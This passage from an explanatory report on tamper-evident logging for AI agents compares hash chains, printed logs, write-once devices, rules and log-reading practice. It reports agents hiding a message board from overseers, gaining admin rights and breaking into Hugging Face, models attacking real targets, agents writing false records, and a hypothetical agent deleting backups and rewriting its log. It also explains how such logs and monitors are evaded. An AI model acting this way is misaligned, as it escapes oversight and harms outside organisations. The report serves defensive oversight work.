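### One code for many agents

Each code in a chain depends on the one before, so entries must be added one at a time. When Shaw's service waited for each entry to reach the disk, one chain on a laptop handled a median of 58.5 decisions a second before answers became slow. That is enough for several hundred agents making a call every ten seconds, but a larger site would need several chains, and printing a code for each would be awkward.

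A hash tree, or Merkle tree, combines any number of entries into one code. Suppose four agents each add an entry, A, B, C and D, during the same minute. The recorder hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one code, the root, remains:

```
a = H(A)      b = H(B)      c = H(C)      d = H(D)
ab = H(a || b)              cd = H(c || d)
root = H(ab || cd)
```

The site proves that B belongs to the tree by showing B and the codes `a` and `cd`. A checker computes `b`, then `ab`, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. The checker never sees A, C or D, so a company could show a customer the one entry about a disputed payment without revealing anything about other customers.

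Doubling the number of entries adds only one code to the proof. For 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 codes of 32 bytes, totaling 640 bytes. It also has to include whether each code goes on the left or the right.

A separate tree for each minute would not fix the order of the minutes, so the roots need a chain of their own. Bindschaedler and colleagues use this formula, in which `M_t` is the root for period t and `R_t` is the code to publish:

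```
R_t = H(M_t || R_{t-1})
```

If the recorder prints `R_t` every minute, a person can check a day's log by recomputing the codes from the file and comparing only the last one with the paper. If the two differ, the person can compare the code from the middle of the day, then from the middle of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. Eleven comparisons are enough to find the first wrong minute among 1,440. The check can then restart from the code printed for that minute, so the rest of the day can still be verified after one altered entry.

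Printing codes instead of text also removes several risks. None of the agent's words reach the printer, so the agent cannot insert control codes or a false entry. It cannot fill the queue by running thousands of commands, because the printer still receives one line a minute. Someone who finds the paper in a bin cannot learn a customer's name from it. The line also serves as the regular message that distinguishes an idle agent from a stopped log.

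The site should print all 64 characters of the fingerprint. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered shortening a code to 20 digits to read it over the telephone. They judged that this would give moderate protection against someone trying to match a particular code, but not against someone who could prepare two versions of a log with the same code beforehand. An agent that writes much of its own log could prepare such versions.

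### From newspapers to certificates

Haber and Stornetta began with the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an invention later. Digital files have no such pages, so Haber and Stornetta wanted a method that did not depend on the medium. A client would send the hash of a document to a time-stamping service, which would return a signed certificate containing the time and some data from the previous client's certificate. The service would also tell the client who came next. Anyone who doubted the date could ask the next client for their certificate, which had to contain the first client's hash, and continue along the chain. The only way to cheat was to prepare a false chain so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up before reaching its end.

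The method later came to depend on paper. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, added hash trees and suggested publishing each day's root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places would keep the newspaper on microfilm, so nobody could change every copy. They also described a company that chains its own accounting records and sends only the latest hash to a service that builds the trees. A site with many agents needs something close to this arrangement.

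The company Surety has used the scheme since 1995, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which includes photographs from 2018 of Haber holding up the code in *The New York Times*. Surety's *Our Technology* describes publishing a summary code in the newspaper every week. Printing a fingerprint of a digital log is therefore well established, although Surety's customers were time-stamping documents rather than recording what AI agents did.

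Schneier and Kelsey worked on a different case, a machine that an intruder may take over while it is out of contact with any trusted computer. Their machine starts with a secret key, `A_0`, and gives a copy to the trusted computer. It uses the current key to compute a check code for each entry, then replaces the key with a hash of itself and destroys the old one:

```
A_{j+1} = H(A_j)
```

An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Hash functions cannot be run backwards, so the intruder cannot compute the earlier keys or forge the earlier entries. The trusted computer still has `A_0`, so it can compute each key in turn and check every entry. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee formally defined this property and named it forward integrity. Paccagnella and colleagues later followed their design when moving the protection into the Linux kernel.

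This works better than an ordinary chain on a laptop or a remote device that has no printer. But the intruder can still delete entries, and the trusted computer discovers the loss only when it next communicates with the device. Schneier and Kelsey wrote that no cryptographic method can prevent deletion, and that preventing it takes hardware such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Their paper cites Stoll's printer in a footnote.

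Certificate Transparency applied hash trees on a much larger scale. Websites prove their identity to browsers with digital certificates, and Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public logs so that anyone can spot one issued to an impostor. A log's operator can prove that a certificate is in the log and that a newer tree contains an older one unchanged. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes a similar log for agents, reports that the system now protects billions of certificates.

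### Outside keepers for agent logs

Many of the 2026 proposals for agent logs combine a chain or a tree with a code kept by someone outside the company, because a tamper-evident log inside a company's own systems still requires outsiders to trust the company (*A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, 2026). The same applies to a printer in the company's building. It protects the log from the agent, but an employee with a key to the room could print new codes to match a rewritten file.

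| Where the latest code goes | How often | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A printer in the operator's building | Every minute | Nobody replaces the paper |
| A newspaper | Every week for Surety | Libraries keep their copies |
| A time-stamping authority | After each batch of entries | The authority dates codes honestly |
| Independent witnesses | Every five minutes in one draft | At least one witness refuses to cooperate in a rewrite |
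| A public blockchain | Every 100 events in one test | The blockchain remains available and nobody can rewrite it |

The time-stamping authority is the simplest of the outside options. *Mandato* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's actions against signed permissions and has an authority periodically date and sign the root of a batch of records. The paper claims that an auditor can then verify completeness as well as integrity, but this holds only for decisions that the system originally recorded.

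Bindschaedler and colleagues send their codes to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, so two firms in a dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for a plain log. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the recorder then had to close a batch and sign its code.

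At the assumed fees, publishing one code for every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network linked to Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Those 1,000 codes would fit on 17 printed pages. Cost is therefore not a strong reason to prefer paper to the cheap network, but a recorder that sends its codes to a printer over a one-way cable doesn't need an internet connection.

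Several other proposals are internet drafts, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and are not standards. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) requires a separate organisation to hold the chain and issue a signed receipt for each record. Emirdag considers the guarantees void if the operator also runs that organisation. If the operator and the organisation collude, they can falsify anything that outsiders check only against their receipts.

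IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026) spreads trust more widely, across a registry and independent witnesses. The registry signs the root of its tree every five minutes, and the witnesses countersign it only after checking that the new tree contains the last one they saw. The registry already serves more than 600 agents, but nobody has yet built a second working version from the draft. Two reviewers each found a case where the checking program verified a signature with a key taken from the file it was checking, so a forger could have supplied a false record with a matching key. A site that prints codes could make the same mistake by comparing the log with the last code in the file instead of the one on paper.

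A printer also does less than a witness, because it will print a code from a rewritten log. Someone can detect the conflict with earlier printed lines only by recomputing the chain. A separate computer could do this every night from its own copy of the log, and a person could then compare the last code with the one on paper.

### Fingerprints compared with full text

In the March case, suppose the agent takes control of the log file at 15:00 and deletes the 14:02:11 entry. The code printed at 14:02 still matches the file, but the code printed at 14:03 doesn't. An investigator can therefore tell that the log was changed somewhere in that minute's entries, but can't recover the deleted line as they could if the log's text had been printed.

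A second copy of the log would supply the original text, and it need not be stored anywhere especially safe. If an old copy on an employee's laptop produces the printed code, its text is genuine, no matter who has had access to the laptop since. A site that prints codes should keep copies of the log in several places, because without a surviving copy the code proves only that a different log once existed.

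The interval between codes creates a more serious weakness. If the agent takes over the machine that computes the codes at 14:02:30, no printed code covers the entry from 14:02:11 yet, so the agent can remove that entry before the next code. The code printed at 14:03 will then always match the false log. Line-by-line printing would have put the entry on paper within a quarter of a second if the printer was idle.

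Printing a code every ten seconds would reduce the exposure but use 144 pages a day, as much paper as printing a line of text for every call by one busy agent. At that rate, codes save paper only when several agents share them. Keeping the computation on the proxy's machine, where the agent cannot run commands, helps more than shortening the interval.

A matching code is also no evidence that an entry was true. Dai and colleagues made Aider write 28 false records, and its chain verified for all of them. Printing the chain's latest code would not have exposed them. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) set out a common format for signed transcripts in *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, and they advertise "Cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior" in their slides of the same name for an IETF meeting. A signature cannot prove that either, because the signer may have recorded something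 that never happened.

*Notarized Agents* (2026) describes a better approach to this problem, in which the service that receives a call from an agent signs a receipt for it. The agent's operator then cannot invent or reword the call without the service's help. Creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and checking one took 0.28. Like a gateway log, receipts cover a payment or an email but not the deletion of the March backups.

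Unlike printed text, a printed code becomes less trustworthy if researchers break its hash function. Haber and Stornetta cited the hash function MD4 as one that seemed reasonably secure, but within a few years researchers could produce two inputs with the same MD4 code. Bayer and colleagues showed that the owner of a document can prepare for this by using a newer function to time-stamp the document and its old certificate together before anyone breaks the old function. For a printed log, that would mean hashing the stored file and its old codes with the new function and printing the result.

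The code will match only if every character in the file stays the same. A program that later saves the same entries with different spacing, or writes a number as `1.0` instead of `1`, will cause a mismatch even though nobody has tampered with anything. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid this by storing events in a format that allows only one way to write each value. A site with an ordinary text log should keep the original file and never let a program reformat it.

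For a few agents, it makes sense to print both the proxy's line for each command and a code every minute. The lines preserve the evidence an investigator is most likely to need, and the code covers everything too bulky to print, such as tool output and long scripts. With 1,200 agents, a site could print codes for the whole log and text only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting backups.

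## The paper itself and other write-once stores

Whether a site prints full lines or only codes, no command can change the printed pages, but a person can. Somebody could tear out the page that records a deletion and put a false one in its place. Anyone walking past could also read the pages, and a fire or a leaking pipe could ruin all of them at once.

### Keeping printed pages complete and legible

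Missing pages are the easiest loss to guard against. Continuous paper is one long strip folded at perforations, and some suppliers print a serial number on every sheet. Suppose line P004417, the request to run `./tidy.sh`, is on sheet 212. Tearing out that sheet leaves a gap in both the sheet numbers and the line numbers. With plain paper, a forger could replace the sheet using a similar printer, but here the forger also needs a blank sheet numbered 212 and has to rejoin the torn perforations at both ends. The site therefore has to guard its blank paper too, and make sure nobody can order a second box with the same numbers.

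Serial numbers do not reveal pages missing from the end. If somebody tears off everything after sheet 211, the remaining sheets are still in order, just as a hash chain still verifies after its latest entries are deleted. Whoever collects the pages should write the last sheet number and the last line number in a book kept in another room. That person can also sign across the perforation before tearing it, so that half the signature stays on the strip in the printer and half leaves with the pages. A second person's signature makes it harder for one employee to swap pages.

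A locked cabinet protects the pages and the secrets on them. The printed strip should run through a slot into its own locked box, so that the person who loads blank paper cannot reach the finished pages. The recorder can also mask passwords before printing. Masking too much would hide evidence, but personal data is hard to remove once printed. If a customer asks the company to delete their details, cutting their name out of the log would damage the record around it.

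How long the text stays readable depends on the printer. Thermal printers, the kind used for till receipts, heat a coating on the paper until it darkens. They need no ribbon, but the text can fade within a few years, or sooner in sunlight or a plastic sleeve, and a hot car can blacken the whole sheet. Dot-matrix printers use a ribbon, and their text usually lasts for decades, which is a good reason to use one for a log.

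A dot-matrix printer also strikes hard enough to print through two-part carbonless paper, which produces a second copy with no extra work. The site can keep the copies in separate buildings under different people, so that a fire destroys only one and a forger has to change both. Both copies are in the same room until somebody separates them, so collecting them every evening limits the possible loss to one day's log.

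### Paper records in voting machines

The best evidence about attacks on a running paper record comes from voting machines. In the 2000s, many American touch-screen machines printed each person's choices on a roll of paper behind a window for the voter to check. In Ohio, that roll was the official ballot in a recount. *EVEREST Evaluation and Validation of Election-Related Equipment Standards and Testing* (McDaniel, Butler and colleagues, 2007) examined machines from three makers for the state.

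The Ohio team found that the voting software on a Hart InterCivic machine had complete control over the printer. Altered software could print BALLOT REJECTED after a voter's genuine choices, then print other choices followed by BALLOT ACCEPTED. It could also run the paper to the end of the roll, which stopped all further printing. California's reviewers had reported the same weakness earlier that year, and the Ohio team confirmed it from the source code.

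An agent could do something similar to a printed log. If it controlled the machine that feeds the printer, it could follow the record of the March deletion with this:

```
P004431  14:05:10  proxy  notice: P004410 to P004420 printed in error
```

The original line would still be on the paper, but a hurried reader might skip it, so readers should know that a later line cannot cancel an earlier one.

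Rewinding the paper gave an attacker less power. A printer from another maker, ES&S, could rewind about half an inch, roughly three lines of text. An attacker couldn't reach earlier voters' records that way, but could print over one line repeatedly until it looked like a paper jam. On the Hart machine, an attacker would first have had to take over the printer's own software.

The ES&S real-time audit log printer connected to the voting machine through a serial cable with no screws or seal. A voter could unplug it and attach a device that printed counterfeit records, or one that imitated the printer so that the machine carried on as though it were still printing. A site that locks up its log printer should therefore protect the cable as well.

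The paper was also easy to destroy. On a Premier machine, the reviewers injected a household chemical into the printer's housing and erased a printed copy of the system log without breaking a seal. They judged that an attacker would need only a few seconds and listed no procedure that would prevent it. California's testers had reported a similar weakness but kept the details out of their public report. The chemical attacked thermal paper, which is another reason to use an inked ribbon. Pressing on the housing could also jam the printer, causing it to print each record on top of the last.

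Locks gave limited protection. The reviewers judged that a paper clip could pick the locks on an ES&S ballot scanner. ES&S used the same two keys for every scanner of that model and sold the keys online for $5 each. Premier's ballot box key also opened Hart's ballot box.

Having both electronic and paper records did not guarantee that one would survive. Somebody with a handheld computer could clear the electronic votes and logs from a group of Hart machines in under 30 seconds. If that person also removed the paper rolls, no record of the votes cast up to then would remain. McDaniel and colleagues noted that the only sign of a related attack would be the number of voters on the sign-in list, which was kept by a second writer.

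The rolls also threatened the secrecy of the vote. They recorded votes in the order people cast them, so anyone who had watched the queue could work out how each person had voted. An agent's log could expose people in a similar way if somebody compared its times with a staff rota or a customer's appointments.

These findings show what is possible but not how often it happens. Bishop (2007) reports in *Overview of Red Team Reports* that California's testers could compromise all three voting systems they attacked, but that they were told to ignore any safeguards counties might have in place. A log printer is also easier to guard than a voting machine, because every voter must spend time alone with the machine.

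### Write-once discs and logging devices

Digital stores hold far more than paper. A box of 2,500 sheets holds about 20 megabytes of text if every line is full. One company computer can produce up to a gigabyte of system logs a day, according to *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022). Printing that much would take about 50 boxes.

Write-once discs and tape can hold enough data, but they are now niche products. *The Reverse File System* (Guardiola Múzquiz, González-Gómez and Soriano-Salvador) reports that Sony launched 5-terabyte discs in 2020 and discontinued them in 2024, and that a drive for write-once tape costs about €4,000. Tape also suits long batches better than single lines. Write-once memory cards and USB drives are smaller and cheaper, but someone has to replace them when they fill up.

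Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog to avoid these drawbacks. It is a small computer with its own storage, connected to the monitored machine by USB. It accepts new entries but has no command that lets the monitored machine change or delete old ones. The parts for the prototype cost $120.

HardLog treats eleven system calls as critical because attackers commonly use them to take control. These include the calls that start a program or change permissions. The monitored machine pauses each critical call until the device confirms that it has received the call's log entry and all earlier ones. Another 33 kinds of call, including reading and deleting files, go ahead immediately, and the machine sends their entries afterward in batches.

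The longest delay for a batched entry is:

```
longest delay = 2 x (time to send a full batch) + a small constant
```

The doubling accounts for an entry that arrives just after a batch starts sending and has to wait for that batch and then for its own. A full 1-megabyte batch took about 6 milliseconds to send. In 1,000 runs designed to overload the system, no entry took longer than 15 milliseconds. With 10-megabyte batches, the delay rose to 83 milliseconds.

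HardLog slowed a range of ordinary programs by 6.3% on average. Sending 1 megabyte to HardLog took 5.9 milliseconds, compared with 23.9 milliseconds for a commercial write-once memory card and 128.2 milliseconds for a commercial write-once USB drive.

In the March case, the script started a program called `rm`, so HardLog would have secured the entry before `rm` could delete anything. If the agent had written a Python script that deleted the files itself, the files could have been deleted up to 15 milliseconds before HardLog secured the entries. HardLog would still have recorded the start of the Python program. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this gap matters little because real attacks take hundreds of milliseconds and usually involve a critical call. But Gandhi and colleagues' attack took 5 milliseconds, so attacks do not always take that long.

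An administrator with the right cryptographic key can remotely delete old HardLog entries to free up space, so HardLog is not strictly write-once. An agent that stole the key could delete entries too. The design also assumes that nobody physically tampers with the device. HardLog is a research prototype. Ahmad and colleagues published its code, which Microsoft hosts and archived in August 2025.

Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues came closer to a digital log printer with Socarrat, a device that costs about €100 and appears to the server as an ordinary USB disk. They defined its goal as the "Continuous Printer Model", after the old practice of printing logs, and summed it up as "What is printed cannot be unprinted." Like a printer, it protects only entries already recorded.

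Socarrat monitors the blocks that the server writes to the disk and identifies which of them add text to the end of the log. It copies those additions to a second log that the server cannot reach, and ignores attempts to change earlier text. The device can also let an intruder edit the visible log while it seals the hidden one. An auditor can then compare the two logs to see what the intruder removed. A printout allows the same comparison only if the site has also kept the edited file.

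Socarrat's weakness is its complexity. The program that interprets the disk blocks has about 8,400 lines of code, and a flaw in it might let an intruder into the device through the USB cable. In case that happens, Socarrat uses changing keys to make its stored entries tamper-evident, much as Schneier and Kelsey's design does. The risk of such a flaw is still some reason to prefer simple printers, as Leyland did.

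An ordinary logging computer is the easiest alternative to set up. If it is on a network, it can store entries within milliseconds, but an agent can attack it like any other server. The one-way serial cable that Lewis and Leyland discussed in 1996 removes most of that risk.

### Cloud storage that blocks deletion

Cloud companies offer storage that prevents files from being deleted for a set period. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues point out that Amazon's version, S3 Object Lock, does not support adding text to an existing file. A recorder therefore has to upload the log in batches, and each line is unprotected until its batch arrives.

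Object Lock has two modes. In governance mode, a user with a special permission can delete a file early. In compliance mode, even the account's most powerful user can delete a file early only by closing the whole account.

The storage is therefore only as separate from the agent as the account that administers it. Suppose the March agent had administrator rights over the company's cloud account because its job was to free up space there. In governance mode, it could delete the file containing the 14:02 line. Compliance mode would prevent that, but the agent could still stop further uploads or shorten the retention period for new files. If the company had encrypted the log with a key in the same account, the agent could also schedule the key for deletion. After the waiting period of at least seven days, the log would still exist but nobody could read it.

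A separate account for logs prevents most of this. The recorder's password should only allow it to add files, and the administrator's password should never be on a machine the agent can reach. Using one company login for both accounts would undo the separation.

The table compares the main options. The delay is the time before an entry is safe from the machine that produced it.

| Store | Who could still alter or delete entries | Delay | Capacity | Searching | Cost |
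|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed paper | Anyone who can reach the pages | A quarter of a second on an idle printer, minutes on a busy one | About 20 megabytes a box | By eye | $275 for a small printer, plus paper |
| Write-once tape | Anyone who can destroy or replace the cartridge | Until the next batch, often hours | 12 terabytes on an LTO-8 cartridge | Slow, because the drive has to wind the tape | About €4,000 for a drive |
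| Recordable disc | Anyone who can damage or replace the disc | Until the next batch | Up to about 100 gigabytes on a Blu-ray disc | Fast once the disc is in a drive | Roughly $100 for a drive |
| Cloud storage with a deletion lock | Users with special permission, or in compliance mode only someone who closes the account | Until the next upload, usually seconds or minutes | Practically unlimited | Fast with the right software | A few cents per gigabyte a month |
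| Separate logging computer | Its administrators and anyone who breaks into it | Under 10 milliseconds at best | The size of its disks | Fast | The price of an old computer |
| HardLog | Anyone with the administrator's key or physical access | None for critical calls, up to 15 milliseconds for others | 250 gigabytes in the prototype | By program and type of event | $120 in parts and a 6.3% slowdown |

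Paper has the smallest capacity and is the hardest to search, but nobody can erase it remotely, whatever passwords they hold or software flaws they exploit. A logging computer on a one-way cable is almost as safe from remote erasure and can hold the whole log, so it is the better choice for most sites. Paper makes more sense as a second record of a few important actions, or where the people who rely on the log do not want to trust any device's software.

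### What rules and draft standards require

None of the main rules on keeping logs requires paper, and few require write-once storage. The relevant control in NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, is AU-9, which, as Jing notes, includes protection against unauthorised modification and deletion. An optional enhancement, AU-9(1), calls for write-once media enforced by hardware, such as recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs. Tapes and USB drives with a write-protection switch do not qualify, because anyone can move the switch back. Another optional enhancement, AU-9(2), calls for storing log records on a physically separate system.

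NIST includes the separate system in its standard set of controls for high-impact government systems, but no standard set includes write-once media. That fits the July 2026 incident, in which a separate system seems to have been enough, at least up to July 13.

US securities rule 17a-4 used to require brokers who kept their mandatory records electronically to store them in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. An amendment adopted in October 2022 also allows a system that records every change and deletion, with its time and where possible the person responsible, and that can recreate the original. A hash chain alone would not qualify, because it cannot recreate the original. The rule covers an agent's log only if the log is among the records a broker has to keep, for example because the agent handles customers' orders.

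Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Neither article requires logs to be hard to alter.

Under a July 2026 amendment, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Zhao and colleagues note that whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use or the product it is part of. An agent that only tidies a company's servers probably would not count as high-risk.

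Work on agents themselves is at an earlier stage. In a February 2026 concept paper on agent identity, NIST asked how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. NIST has also planned versions of its security catalogue for single agents and groups of agents. Its July 2026 draft on documenting AI covers only datasets and models, and leaves whole systems to later work.

AIMS, an internet draft published by an IETF working group in September 2026, is more specific and states that "Audit records MUST be tamper-evident". Numbered and signed paper could arguably meet that requirement, but a hash chain whose latest hash is held by another organisation could do so at a much lower cost. The draft is still in progress and creates no legal duty.

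Zhao and colleagues found a gap in the draft's minimum contents for a record. Each record must include the action the agent requested, but it can omit details such as the recipient of an email. By the same reasoning, a record of the March deletion could meet the minimum without naming the directory.

Two standards on AI logging are also close to completion. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft stage in August 2026, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval in September. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, lists auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but it is a non-binding report by researchers and officials.

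### Printouts as evidence in US courts

The US Federal Rules of Evidence give paper no preference, though Leyland thought juries trust it more. Rule 1001 counts any printout of electronic data as an original if it reflects the data accurately. A company could therefore print its log file a year after the event and still offer the court an original.

The company would also have to show that the log is what the company says it is. Rule 901 allows it to do this by describing the system that produced the record and showing that the system gives accurate results. Since 2017, Rule 902 has allowed a qualified person to certify this in writing instead of testifying. The same rule covers copies of electronic data verified by a reliable method, such as comparing digital fingerprints, so a company can prove that a digital log is authentic without keeping a paper one.

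A log may also have to satisfy the rule against hearsay, which limits the use of statements made outside court. Rule 803 makes an exception for records that a business routinely makes at the time of an event, unless the other side shows that they are untrustworthy. Many courts do not apply the hearsay rule to records that a machine produces automatically, because no person made the statement. Under either approach, a lawyer could point out that the agent had controlled the program that wrote the log.

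The advantage of printing each line immediately is therefore more practical than legal. An employee could testify to collecting and signing sheet 212 on the evening of the March deletion, before anyone knew that the backups mattered. If the company printed the log a year later, it would have to explain who could have edited the file in the meantime.

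## Who reads and keeps the record

If an employee signs sheet 212 on the evening of the March deletion and locks it away without reading it, the company has good evidence of what the agent did, but nobody there knows that the backups are gone. Someone has to read the log and understand it to detect a problem, and then act on it. The people who keep the pages can also lose them, withhold them or show outsiders only some of them.

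### Warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble several weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents' first message board began on May 12, when an agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a note for other agents in Artifactory, the program that supplied them all with software packages. According to OpenAI, other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

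On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about something scanning the research network for open ports. Responders traced the scan to a run of ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test, and worked out that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

By July 4, the agents' activity had knocked Artifactory out of service. Responders found that somebody had gained administrator rights, and they took it offline on July 5. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the leaders of this response were unaware of the message board and did not see why the agents' communication mattered. Rebuilding Artifactory cleared the board as a side effect. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7. Agents had set up a new board by the next day, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging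 Face. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI connected it to its agents.

A printer would probably have changed little. Staff had preserved the old server's storage when they took it offline, so the first board's messages presumably survived. The responders on June 27 had understood much of what the agents were doing. But their knowledge did not reach the people in charge a week later, and no rule required anyone to stop the run.

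OpenAI has since begun writing clearer rules on when staff must pass a concern on, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, it expects responders to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A site with a log printer needs a similar rule, because the first person to see the line about `/srv/backups/march` may be the person who refills the paper. The rule could list a few kinds of line, such as any deletion of backups, name the person to phone, and let the reader stop the agent if nobody answers.

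OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring, in which AI models read agents' reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI had improved its monitors for the investigation using what it knew the agents had done. The alert on June 27 had reached the right people, but it didn't stop anything.

### How much there is to read

An agent that makes a call every ten seconds produces 8,640 log lines a day at one line per call. A person spending one second on each line would need 2.4 hours to read them, so a site with 1,200 such agents would need 360 people reading for eight hours a day. Reading whole transcripts takes far longer, and many of those from the Hugging Face incident ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of five million tokens is roughly 3.75 million words, which would take around 250 hours to read at 250 words a minute.

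METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates that the agents used about $400,000 in free API credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much for the investigators to check fully.

METR called these agents "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Like the failure of METR's search to find the false tool calls, these were errors in reading the transcripts, not in the transcripts themselves. METR thought that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most such errors, but that nobody could have done the investigation in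 six days without AI.

The investigators, too, misread the agents' messages. They first thought the word PHASEONE meant a stage in a project, and an exact printout would not have made its meaning any clearer. On their third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating.

Anthropic had to search a much larger collection, about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its models might have had internet access. In July 2026 it used AI agents to search them, and it reported three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering files for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, whose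 record had been available for about seven months before anyone noticed what was in it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Anthropic has not reported anything that the second search missed, but that search could find only what the first pass flagged. All four incidents came from tests built by one outside partner, so finding them again is weak evidence that the method would catch a different kind of incident. The method would probably have missed the March deletion because it involved no web address.

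Anthropic also changed its interpretation of transcripts it had already read. In July it said the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they repeatedly wrote in their reasoning. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased, because the models had disregarded considerable evidence that the targets were real. It added that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. Anyone reading a printed transcript could make the same mistake, since the printout proves only that the model wrote the words.

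### How well people check

People can overlook an altered record even when it is a single page listing their own choices. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard and colleagues (2020) held a mock election in which machines changed one choice on each of 241 voters' printed ballots. Without prompting, 40% of the voters reviewed their ballots and only 6.6% told a poll worker about an error. Voters caught the error much more often when they had a written list of choices and a poll worker reminded them to check the ballot against it.

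Those voters had made their choices minutes earlier, while a person reading an agent's log has thousands of lines and no memory of the events, although looking carefully may be their job. The finding about the written list is more useful for log printing, because it suggests giving readers a second record to compare with the paper. The volunteers in Dai and colleagues' tests had only the transcript, and they missed most of the altered copies.

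Companies have often failed to read their logs. Verizon's 2010 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found evidence of the breach in the log files of 86% of victims, yet outsiders discovered 61% of the breaches. The report covered only breaches that Verizon or the US Secret Service had investigated, so it leaves out attacks that companies stopped early because somebody read the log. Its figures therefore probably understate how useful log reading is.

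At Berkeley, the printouts were valuable partly because Stoll and his colleagues kept reading them for ten months. They had one intruder to follow and a strong interest in catching him. Someone assigned to read routine lines about a well-behaved agent has neither and will probably start to skim. A site can test for this by having an agent run a harmless command that resembles a dangerous one, such as deleting a dummy backup, and timing how long the reader takes to report it. Because the agent really runs the command, the test adds no false entry to the permanent record.

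### Checking a random sample

A site that cannot read every page can compare a random sample with the digital log. Suppose the site has 10,000 printed pages, about ten weeks of one busy agent's calls, and somebody has altered the digital version of 50 of them. The chance that a sample contains none of the 50 is:

```
9,950/10,000 x 9,949/9,999 x 9,948/9,998 x ...
```

The product has one fraction for each page in the sample. It falls below 0.05 after 581 pages, so a sample of that size has a 95% chance of including at least one altered page. At two minutes a page, the comparison would take about 19 hours.

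The sample has to be much larger if fewer pages are altered or the checker is less careful. The table gives the number of pages needed for a 95% chance of detecting at least one alteration.

| Altered pages among 10,000 | If the checker notices every difference | If the checker notices half of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 581 | About 1,160 |
| 10 | About 2,590 | About 5,180 |
| 5 | About 4,510 | About 9,010 |
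| 1 | 9,500 | Not possible, since checking every page gives only a 50% chance |

An agent hiding the March deletion would need to alter only one page. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find a single hidden action, though it is good for finding widespread editing or a fault that keeps dropping lines from the file. For rare and serious actions, the checker should look up every printed line of a chosen kind, such as every deletion, in the file. The check has to start from the paper because a search of the file can't find a line that somebody removed from it.

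The checker should draw the sample after the pages have been collected, using dice or another unpredictable method. An employee who knew in advance which pages the checker would pick could alter the others without being caught. A site that also prints fingerprints does not need sampling to detect changes to its digital log.

### Scanning errors

If the pages are scanned, a program can do the comparison, but the software that converts the images to text makes mistakes. If it read 99.9% of characters correctly, a page of 60 lines of 80 characters, or 4,800 characters, would have about five errors. The 581 pages in the sample would have about 2,800, and any real alterations would be hidden among them.

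A small difference can matter, as between deleting `/data1` and deleting `/data7`, so the program can't safely ignore small differences, even though doing so would remove most of these false alarms. It is better for the recorder to add a short check code, computed from the text, to the end of each line before printing it. If the scanned text does not match its code, the program has probably misread the line, and a person can look at the page. If the text matches its code but differs from the digital log, somebody has probably changed the log. A code of four characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, would miss only about one misread line in 65,000.

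Printed fingerprints are easier to scan. A misreading usually changes one or two of the 64 characters, while altering the log changes about 60 of them.

A scanner can also produce a clear image with the wrong characters in it. In 2013, the German computer scientist David Kriesel discovered that some Xerox machines were swapping digits in scanned documents. To save space, the machines stored one picture of a character and reused it for others that looked similar, so a 6 could appear as a sharp 8. A site should therefore keep the paper after scanning it.

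### AI models as readers

An AI model can read far more of a log than any person, but much of what it reads is text that the agent wrote. An agent could, for example, add a comment to its command:

```
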